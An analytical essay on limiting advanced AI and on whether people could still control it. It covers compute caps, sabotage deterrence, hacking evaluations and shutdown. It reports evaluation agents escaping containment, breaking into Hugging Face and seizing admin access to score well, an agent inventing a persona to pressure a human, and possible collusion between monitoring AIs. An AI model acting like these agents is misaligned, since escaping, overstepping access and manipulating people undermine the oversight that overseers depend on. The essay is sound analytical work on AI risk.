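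Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model internally to develop the next one.

Such a wait would limit how often a company could produce a new model. According to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by TechTrenches, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. If a company takes 180 days to build each model, a 90-day wait makes the time between models half as long again. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would make that time ten times as long, and no company could produce more than about four models a year. A 14-day wait would still allow about 15. The rule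 would have the most effect when AI research was moving fastest, but it wouldn't limit how much better each new model could be. Anthropic also exempts safety research from its own wait and decides for itself which work qualifies.

### Keeping trusted systems ahead

Barak's plan, which Mowshowitz summarises in *Being Against Handoverism*, would give trusted AI systems a lead over untrusted ones. That lead might not be enough without a cap on speed.

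Suppose an untrusted AI becomes dangerous to the world at a capability of 100, trusted systems are at 90, untrusted ones are at 70, and both improve by 10 a year. In three years the untrusted systems reach 100, even though the trusted ones are still 20 ahead. Trusted AIs could delay this by repairing software and strengthening other defences. If their work raised the danger threshold by 5 a year, untrusted systems would reach it after six years instead of three. If people also limited the untrusted systems' improvement to 5 a year, those systems would never reach it.

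Faster progress can also widen the gap between the newest model and the best trusted one, because people need time to check a new model before they can trust it. If the checks take a year and AI improves by 10 points a year, the best trusted model is 10 points behind the newest. If AI improves three times as fast and the checks still take a year, it is 30 points behind. The most capable systems could then be the ones people have least reason to trust, which is the reverse of what Barak wants.

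If this approach succeeded, the trusted AIs could still get arbitrarily far ahead of people unless there were a further limit. People would then depend on those AIs' values as much as they would with Alexander's AI army.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, is mainly about the gap between rival states. A state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals because it might either control the AI and dominate them or lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance before it succeeds. The rivals might begin with spying and covert hacking, move on to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb data centres.

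The strategy is named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens terrible punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before a bid for AI dominance succeeds and may do no more than wreck the project.

Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and loses 20 by attempting it. If sabotage only makes the attempt fail, the state gains by trying unless its rivals have at least an 80% chance of stopping it. If rivals who stop the attempt would also retaliate, and the state would lose another 60, a 50% chance is enough to deter it. Deterrence by sabotage alone therefore requires rivals to be very good at detecting an attempt in time.

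Satellite images can reveal a huge data centre but not a better training method. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. Rivals might therefore overlook a dangerous project, or attack an ordinary commercial one because they mistake it for an attempt to rule the world.

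Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states reduce these risks by making clear what would provoke them, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities. A leading state could also show restraint by accepting inspectors before its rivals did, or by stopping at an announced ceiling while it was still ahead. Such steps are believable because a state that planned to dominate others would give up much more by taking them than a state that didn't. But a rival could use the time to catch up and then refuse to stop.

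Even perfect deterrence between states might leave people far behind AI. If two states' systems improved at the same rate, neither state would have reason to fear domination by the other, however powerful the systems became. The threat of sabotage would limit the gap between AI and people only if the states also feared losing control of AI.

### Chips that could enforce a cap

States would have less need to guess if AI chips could show what their owners had used them for. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would later have to give inspectors a training record that matched the fingerprints, and the inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check the record.

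Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden project had used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, a random check of 100 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Checking 300 would raise the chance to 95%. This works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. To help locate a chip, they can time its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres from that computer.

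A stricter design would make each chip stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. Either kind of cap could apply to everyone, which would limit both gaps, or only to certain countries, which would protect the leader's advantage. However, existing chips lack these features, and a government can try to tamper with chips in its own buildings.

A fixed cap on computing power also weakens as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, 10²⁶ operations would achieve nine times as much after two years. To keep AI at the same level, the authority would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year. After ten years the cap would be about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, which a single leading AI chip from 2024 could perform in about seven weeks. So a lasting cap would have to restrict research as well as data centres.

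### Stopping, or pausing until security improves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. They would put every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring, and suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips from 2024. They would also ban publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI methods, and they want states to be willing to destroy a data centre that defies the ban on superintelligence.

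Supporters of a ban on more capable AI reject limits that are raised in stages, because someone would have to recognise the last safe limit. In their view, nobody understands AI well enough to do that, and people would get no second attempt if they set the limit too high. A ban would stop the gap between AI and people from growing, but it would also preserve whatever lead one country or company had when the ban began.

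In 2014, Christiano doubted that any one project would gain a decisive lead. In his November 2026 lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) present in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping will matter more.

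A company could build a very powerful AI, decide that it was unsafe to use, and then have it stolen. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano's worry that the methods for building such an AI could also leak. If the chance of theft were 5% a month, the total chance over a one-year delay would be 46%. Better security that cut the monthly chance to 0.5% would reduce the total to 6%. Pausing before the powerful system exists gives the company time to improve security while there is less to steal.

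### Cheating, delay and the power to enforce limits

Few companies want to slow down first. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable, but when companies make promises on these terms, one breach can lead them all to back out. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of keeping an agreement, and a single breach ends it, the agreement has about a one in three chance of surviving.

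A limit also makes cheating more valuable. A secret advance may bring only a few months' lead when every company is free to improve, but if the others have all stopped, a company that cheats can keep its lead until they find out. Voluntary restraint is also hard to verify. Anthropic says it delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, but TechTrenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date.

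Delay could also lead to deaths. Lambert, Sun and Schneider, in *ModelTalk*, discuss how an 18-month pause might set back cancer cures. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent one death in ten as soon as it arrived, an 18-month delay would mean 9 million more deaths. But if an AI takeover would kill all 8 billion people, a pause that lowered the chance of takeover by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points would save as many lives on average.

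Anyone who shares Christiano's estimate of the danger will think that threshold is easy to meet. The downside of a pause matters much more to someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, or who expects a pause to hand the lead to a less careful developer. Rodriguez adds that stopping work on stronger AI wouldn't take away existing systems, which researchers have barely begun to use. Some of the 9 million might therefore still be saved.

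The authority that enforced a limit could upset the balance of power. If it could disable any chip in the world, it could favour one country's companies or switch off a political opponent's computers. If it exempted its own research, it would have the only AI above the limit, and its leaders might gain a decisive strategic advantage that no one else could legally match. A human or AI attacker who broke into the licensing system would gain some of the same power.

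Dividing control of the ceiling among several governments would make it harder for a dictator to seize. Suppose five governments each hold a key, any three keys can change the rules, and each government has an independent 10% chance of falling to a would-be dictator. The chance of dictators holding at least three keys is then under 1%, compared with 10% if one government controls everything. But any three governments could also lawfully use their keys to lower the ceiling for the other two. And if the ceiling proved too high, three governments profiting from it could refuse to lower it.

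## Whether people could still stop an advanced AI: evidence from hacking, war and policing

If governments set a limit on AI too high, or never agreed on one, people would have to stop a dangerous system with whatever force they still controlled. They would need to keep it out of their computer networks, command armies and police that it didn't control, and be able to switch it off. The evidence is best for hacking, because researchers can let an AI attack a realistic test network without hurting anyone, but they can't run a comparable experiment with a war.

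### An attack on a hardened network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research and had the protections a careful firm would buy, such as encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

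Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the range, a simulated network used for security testing. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further instructions. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
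|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's easier network test, which has a weakness built in, in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that leading models complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the estimate was 8 months. At the newer rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older rate.

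Several conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. The models lacked the safeguards that make public versions refuse such work. A setup error let them reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. No security staff watched the network, one of Windows' built-in defences was off, and the company had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided.

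The test's lack of defenders matters most, because a faster model would leave them less time to respond even if it were no better at hiding. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance each hour of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on. The chance of such an alarm would be 99% over GPT-6 Astra's median run and 80% over GPT-6.2 Astra's. It would be 43% over the newer model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

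AISI regards its results as a minimum, since better tools or a larger budget could improve them. But these models still fail against some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated elite. A stronger model would presumably find more ways in, but tests on an unwatched network can't show how well it would hide from people looking for it.

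The safeguards missing from the test are also weaker than they seem. OpenAI reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests that try to trick the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a criminal who made 30 attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success, although OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely. Refusals can hold back a human criminal, but because they come from the model's own training, they wouldn't restrain a model whose values had gone wrong.

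### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A company can also spend $168 to attack its own network. In Zero Energy, the models found a setup error that AISI's own review had missed, which shows why a company might want to do this. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed.

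Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends on who has the better model and who uses it first. Suppose a network has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The defender's AI has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, and the attacker's AI then has a 90% chance of finding each flaw that remains.

| Situation | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| Both use the same model, which always finds the same flaws | Close to zero |
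| They use different models of equal ability | 61% |
| The defender's model finds 70% of flaws and the attacker's finds 95% | 97% |

Defenders currently have roughly the advantage over criminals described in the first row, because the companies that own the strongest models can offer them to defenders before anyone else gets an equivalent. That lead may be short, since the NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, to reach this level of ability during 2027. In its own 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models at hacking by 6 to 10 months, and a later comparison found smaller gaps.

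Finding a flaw is also quicker than fixing it everywhere. The NCSC wants organisations to repair exposed systems within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot repair or monitor. Many organisations will struggle to do either, particularly those that still use old systems to pay pensions or run factories.

Defenders against a misaligned AI would be in the situation described in the third row. The attacker would be the newest model, and people would have to defend with older models or with copies of the one they distrusted. Evidence that AI helps companies resist criminals therefore doesn't show that AI would help people resist a stronger AI.

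### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, published by OpenAI, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs won't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, the US National Security Agency, which had referred to the discoveries three days earlier, called them a "significant threat".

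This is close to the best case for defenders. The companies found the problem, told a government before telling the public, and already had a replacement to recommend. Even so, they had expected their own switch to take several years and are now trying to finish it in the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will take longer. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored until they can read them.

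Cryptography keeps secrets and also proves who sent an order. If weaknesses like these affected digital signatures, an attacker might be able to forge commands to a drone or a data centre, including a command to ignore the off switch. The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect signatures.

Until everyone has switched, those who know the methods have an advantage over those who don't. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Their statement suggests that they are continuing because they think stopping wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves two companies to decide how much of the world's security to test.

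The announcement doesn't show that a strong enough AI could break every cipher. The one-time pad, an old method, is provably unbreakable if its users keep the key secret and never reuse it. However, the key has to be as long as the message, which makes the method impractical for most purposes, and an intruder who steals the key can read the message.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026 that AI models in one of its hacking evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, earlier that month. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to score well on the test. They also reached customer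 accounts on at least two other services and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the evaluation.

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the suspicious activity to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Becker's condition for deterrence assumes that detection leads to a penalty, but no penalty followed here. When the agents later reached Hugging Face, that company's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

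OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, to assess the models' behaviour. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Anthropic then disclosed three occasions when its own models had escaped test environments and gained access to other systems. Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require developers to build "kill switches" for rapid shutdown.

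On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules, Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. These responses came seven weeks after the disclosure, and at AISI's February rate, the length of hacking task that AI can complete grows by about a quarter in that time.

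### Two readings of the same incident

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, treats the incident as a small version of a takeover attempt. According to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin's edition of his lectures, it "followed almost the same arc" as such an attempt would. But the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they didn't try to take over completely. Christiano argues that training rewards models for high scores, and that taking over the grading system is sometimes the surest way to get one. He thinks humanity might find it hard to recover if a model several generations more capable did the same thing.

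Mowshowitz says that last claim is the one many people will doubt. He agrees with it but lists ways such an incident could end better. The AI might get its reward and not try to control anything else, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time.

AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter based on the view that AI will transform society gradually, as earlier technologies did, treats the incident mainly as a security failure. It argues that OpenAI would have prevented the break-in if it had used known methods of AI control, which are external restrictions on what a system can do, regardless of its values. It also argues that rogue agents are not catastrophic by default and that people should defend against specific risks, of which hacking is the most urgent. It points out that the agents were bad at covering their tracks and that the public reacted fiercely while the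 harm was still small.

The two readings are compatible as accounts of what happened, but they differ on what would happen with stronger models. Suppose known controls stop 99% of escape attempts, but a company fails to apply them in one test out of ten, and every attempt in those tests succeeds. About 11% of all attempts would then succeed. Perfecting the controls would reduce that only to 10%, while applying the existing ones every time would reduce it to 1%. The newsletter is right to stress management and habits if today's companies are like this one. But if models improved until the same controls stopped only 70% of attempts, 30% would succeed even at a company that always applied them, which is the situation Christiano is worried about.

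*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that controlling AI is an unsolved problem and that control methods will need heavy investment to keep pace with AI. It also acknowledges that its assumption that companies would take basic precautions was too confident. This makes the paper somewhat less reassuring, because even effective control methods won't protect people if competing companies are too rushed to use them.

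The incident shows that current AI systems can break into real companies without anyone telling them to. It is poor evidence that they would fight to stay in control, since the agents were trying to get a score and defenders stopped them. The traces they left are only mildly reassuring, because an AI that left none wouldn't have appeared in the news.

### Weapons and the people who operate them

Human soldiers still do most of an army's work, but some weapons already act without a person approving each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. In Ukraine, some attack drones can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. People still load, launch and repair these weapons and decide where to send them.

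An autonomous drone can resist jamming because it doesn't rely on a control signal, but without that signal people can't call it back. Two armies trying to withstand each other's jamming may therefore both end up with weapons they can't recall. This could happen even if the AI isn't misaligned, because armies have an ordinary military reason to remove human control.

A person who stays involved in an AI system's decisions may not have much control over them. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts had to examine targets independently. US policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

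The understanding between the United States and China is similarly vague. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China's more general account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Both governments may well be sincere, since neither gains from a war that its own machines start. But a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Each government would have to trust the other or inspect its weapons' code, and neither is likely to allow such inspections.

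This evidence does not show whether an AI could defeat people in a war. Today's autonomous weapons serve one group of people against another, so their record is better evidence about the balance among humans than between humans and AI. An AI that wanted to use an army against people would have to be put in command of it or break into its systems, so the hacking results are also relevant to war. A hacker who takes over an uncrewed tank controls it directly, whereas taking over a crewed tank's radio only lets the hacker try to persuade the crew, who may refuse.

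### A supplier that set conditions

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance tested another way to limit military AI, refusal by the supplier. In February, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #157* that the Pentagon was close to taking one of two extreme steps against the company, and that either would badly damage national security. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain threat", which according to Reason would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and other large companies to cut their business ties with it. In May, the two sides were still in court and negotiating privately.

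Anthropic had some power because the Pentagon depended on it, a dependence Emil Michael complained about. This power shrinks as the number of suppliers grows. If four companies could do the job and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be only about 6%. A government could also train its own model or use an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

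The dispute also shows how much power governments have over AI companies. Besides threatening Anthropic's business with the label, the Trump administration used export controls to slow the company's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to FedScoop. A government with this power could probably force a company to switch off a dangerous model, or one that refused to help with something illegal. In both cases the pressure works because executives fear losing their business, so it would have no direct effect on an AI that had stopped obeying them.

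### Surveillance and arrest

Although police can't arrest an AI, they can arrest the people who work for it. An AI with few robots would need people to rent buildings, move equipment or repair machines, and any of them could inform the police. If it recruited 20 people who knew what they were involved in, and each had an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%. If most of them thought they were working for an ordinary company, and the chance for each fell to 1%, the chance of at least one informing would be 18%.

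AI surveillance should make such helpers easier to find, as it already has for people in general. According to leaked Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in 2017. Officials then had human police take 15,683 of them to camps and detain another 706 on criminal charges.

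In most AI policing, software still does the monitoring and officers make the arrests. The officers can refuse or make mistakes, and there are only so many of them. Software removes the staffing limit on surveillance first, so a government could identify everyone likely to resist a handover or a coup well before it had machines able to detain them.

Whether surveillance helps people against AI depends on who runs it. If a police force relied on one AI to decide whom to investigate, and that AI left its own helpers off the list, the police would never find out about them. The force could run a second developer's system on the same data and compare the results, or add a few known suspects to the data to check that both systems found them. Those precautions would probably work against current models. With much more capable models, the police would have to deal with the risk that the two systems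 collude, and the AI might have far more information about the officers than they had about it.

### Switching it off

AI systems run on chips in data centres that need electricity, and people control all three. So far, when developers have caught a model misbehaving, they have been able to stop it. For example, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. Running a leading model takes expensive specialised chips, so an escaped copy couldn't run on a laptop.

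In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano argued that shutdown is harder than this suggests. After a takeover, he says, a president who tried to stop the AI systems would have no more effect than one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks AI could gain that much power through hacking, persuasion, new weapons and control of robots.

His argument about shutdown is mainly political. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his view that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people couldn't tell whether the cause was an AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company abusing it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports his view that anyone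 who stopped using AI would run risks if others kept using it.

Officials' willingness to refuse suspicious orders helps protect a country against coups, but it could also make an AI harder to shut down. An official ordered to cut power to the country's data centres, during an emergency he can't verify, might refuse because he thinks the president is seizing power, and sometimes he'd be right. An AI trying to avoid shutdown could stop him by convincing him that the order was suspicious, even if he didn't believe the AI was harmless.

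Current systems have shown a little of this behaviour. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts Christiano's example of a Claude agent that invented a second persona to put social pressure on a human in its way. This falls far short of dividing a government. But OpenAI's staff let their test continue in June even though no AI was trying to confuse them.

Dependence on AI would make hesitation more likely. Suppose that shutting down a country's AI services for a week costs $50 billion and, if a threat is real, prevents $500 billion of damage. Officials should then act if they think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If their estimate is 25%, they would act unless the AI spread enough rival explanations to lower it to 8%. But if greater reliance on AI raised the cost of a shutdown to $200 billion, the threshold would rise to 40%, and they would wait at 25% even without being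 deceived. A takeover would do far more than $500 billion of damage, so officials who knew that the threat was a possible takeover should act even if the probability was very small, but they might not recognize the danger until late.

An AI is also harder to stop when many people have to act separately to shut it down. Suppose it is running in 20 data centres under different owners, and each owner has an independent 95% chance of shutting down within the day. The chance that all 20 do so is 36%. If each owner's chance is 99%, it rises to 82%. One holdout might be harmless if the AI could do little with the machines it had left, but it could also copy itself to new ones before that owner shut it down. A central switch would remove the need for agreement among owners, but it would also be a target for hackers and dictators.

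Governments could rehearse shutting down an AI to learn how long it takes to reach the owners of the computers it runs on, who has the authority to give the order, and which hospitals would lose their records when those computers stop. A drill couldn't show how a much more capable AI would behave while people prepared to switch it off.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers go ahead at full speed. In September he had given a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He calls any such number a subjective opinion. The rise over two months reflects how quickly AI has been improving and is not direct evidence that a shutdown would fail.

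People's strongest physical advantage over AI is that it needs them to keep the power stations running, and this advantage may also last the longest. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, Scott Alexander suggests that an AI might wait until it had taken over most jobs and was advising the people who still had one. For much of that time, people would still be physically able to shut the AI down. But AI systems would increasingly replace the engineers at the power stations, and a minister deciding whether to cut the supply would probably ask another AI for advice.

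## Whether one system or coalition can gain a lasting lead

A minister who distrusts one AI's advice can ask another, but that only helps if the second AI is nearly as good as the first. Rival companies, foreign armies and police forces that compare two developers' systems rely on the same condition. It would no longer hold if one system or coalition gained a decisive strategic advantage. Whether any can do so depends on how far ahead the leader is, whether the gap grows, and whether a lead in ability becomes a lead in power.

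### How a lead in time becomes a lead in ability

Suppose two companies improve along the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every three months, the leader's system is 4 times as capable, because six months is two doublings. In general, with a lead of L months and a doubling time of d months, the leader's system is 2^(L/d) times as capable.

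| Ability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The rows for 7 and 3.5 months use measured rates. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes the evaluator METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time people take to do it. METR's older estimate was that this length doubled every 7 months, but among more recent models it doubled about every 3.5 months. A company that stayed six months behind the leader would have gone from handling tasks 55% as long as the leader's to tasks 30% as long, even though it was improving faster than before.

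If capability doubles at a steady rate, a leader with a fixed head start stays ahead by the same factor. The factor grows if progress keeps speeding up, which could happen if each AI helps build the next one faster. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. A leader six months ahead would be 1.4 times as capable as the follower after one year, 2 times after three years, 3.5 times after four, and 8.6 times after four and a half. Progress would have to slow before five years, when the formula gives infinite capability, but the follower could be far behind before it slowed.

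Even a factor of 4 may not be decisive, because the leader has to defeat everyone else combined. If strength adds up, six followers with a strength of 1 each outweigh a leader with 4. Two leaders with 4 each would outweigh the six if they joined forces, so a coalition could dominate when none of its members could do so alone. But strength doesn't always add up. For example, a hundred weak chess players who vote on each move will lose to a grandmaster.

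Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. To achieve that within a six-month lead, the team's AI would have to double in ability about every two weeks. By the same reasoning, a company with a $100 billion budget would need only a 100-fold jump, or a doubling about every four weeks. Both rates are much faster than any METR has measured.

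### How close the leading developers are

The leading AI companies were very close in capability in 2024. Epoch AI lists the record scores on its general capability index among models that don't reason at length before answering. The record passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in June 2024, to Google in September, back to Anthropic in October, to Google in December and to OpenAI in February 2025. Successive records in 2024 were less than three points apart, while the margin of error on a single score could span nine points. OpenAI had an early lead in reasoning models, which the list leaves out.

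According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. More recent evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic separately found the weaknesses in internet cryptography, so neither had a monopoly on an ability that could matter a great deal in a conflict. Companies that are close to each other can still be far ahead of everyone else. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz warns that some new AI abilities might be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead over other models.

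Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test of text prediction, which allows an unusually direct comparison. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, its loss was 0.819, compared with about 0.76 for the OpenAI model that began solving major problems in mathematics. That gap equals less than five months of progress at the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since early 2026, or more than two and a half years at the rate of the previous few years. However, Microsoft is a poor stand-in for an independent rival because it is a long-standing partner of OpenAI. Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

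Comparisons of public products can also miss a lead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. It had also held back Mythos from February to June that year. TechTrenches quotes Amodei's view that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that holds back a model gives up a commercial advantage, but it can still use the model itself. If one company keeps each new model in-house for four months and its rival releases models at once, the first company is four months ahead when their public products look equally good.

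### Whether the gap is growing

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to their findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup.

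It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole had become only about twice as fast.

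The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive by comparison. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this.

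Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which suggests Anthropic thinks it has knowledge that its rivals lack.

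Faster progress at one company doesn't show that it is gaining a lead, because its rivals may be speeding up too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was 1.9 times the old pace for Anthropic and 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. If Anthropic were moving at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival at 1.4, Anthropic would gain half a year of progress at the old pace on the rival every year. The rival would need more than four months to make that up. But METR suggests that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

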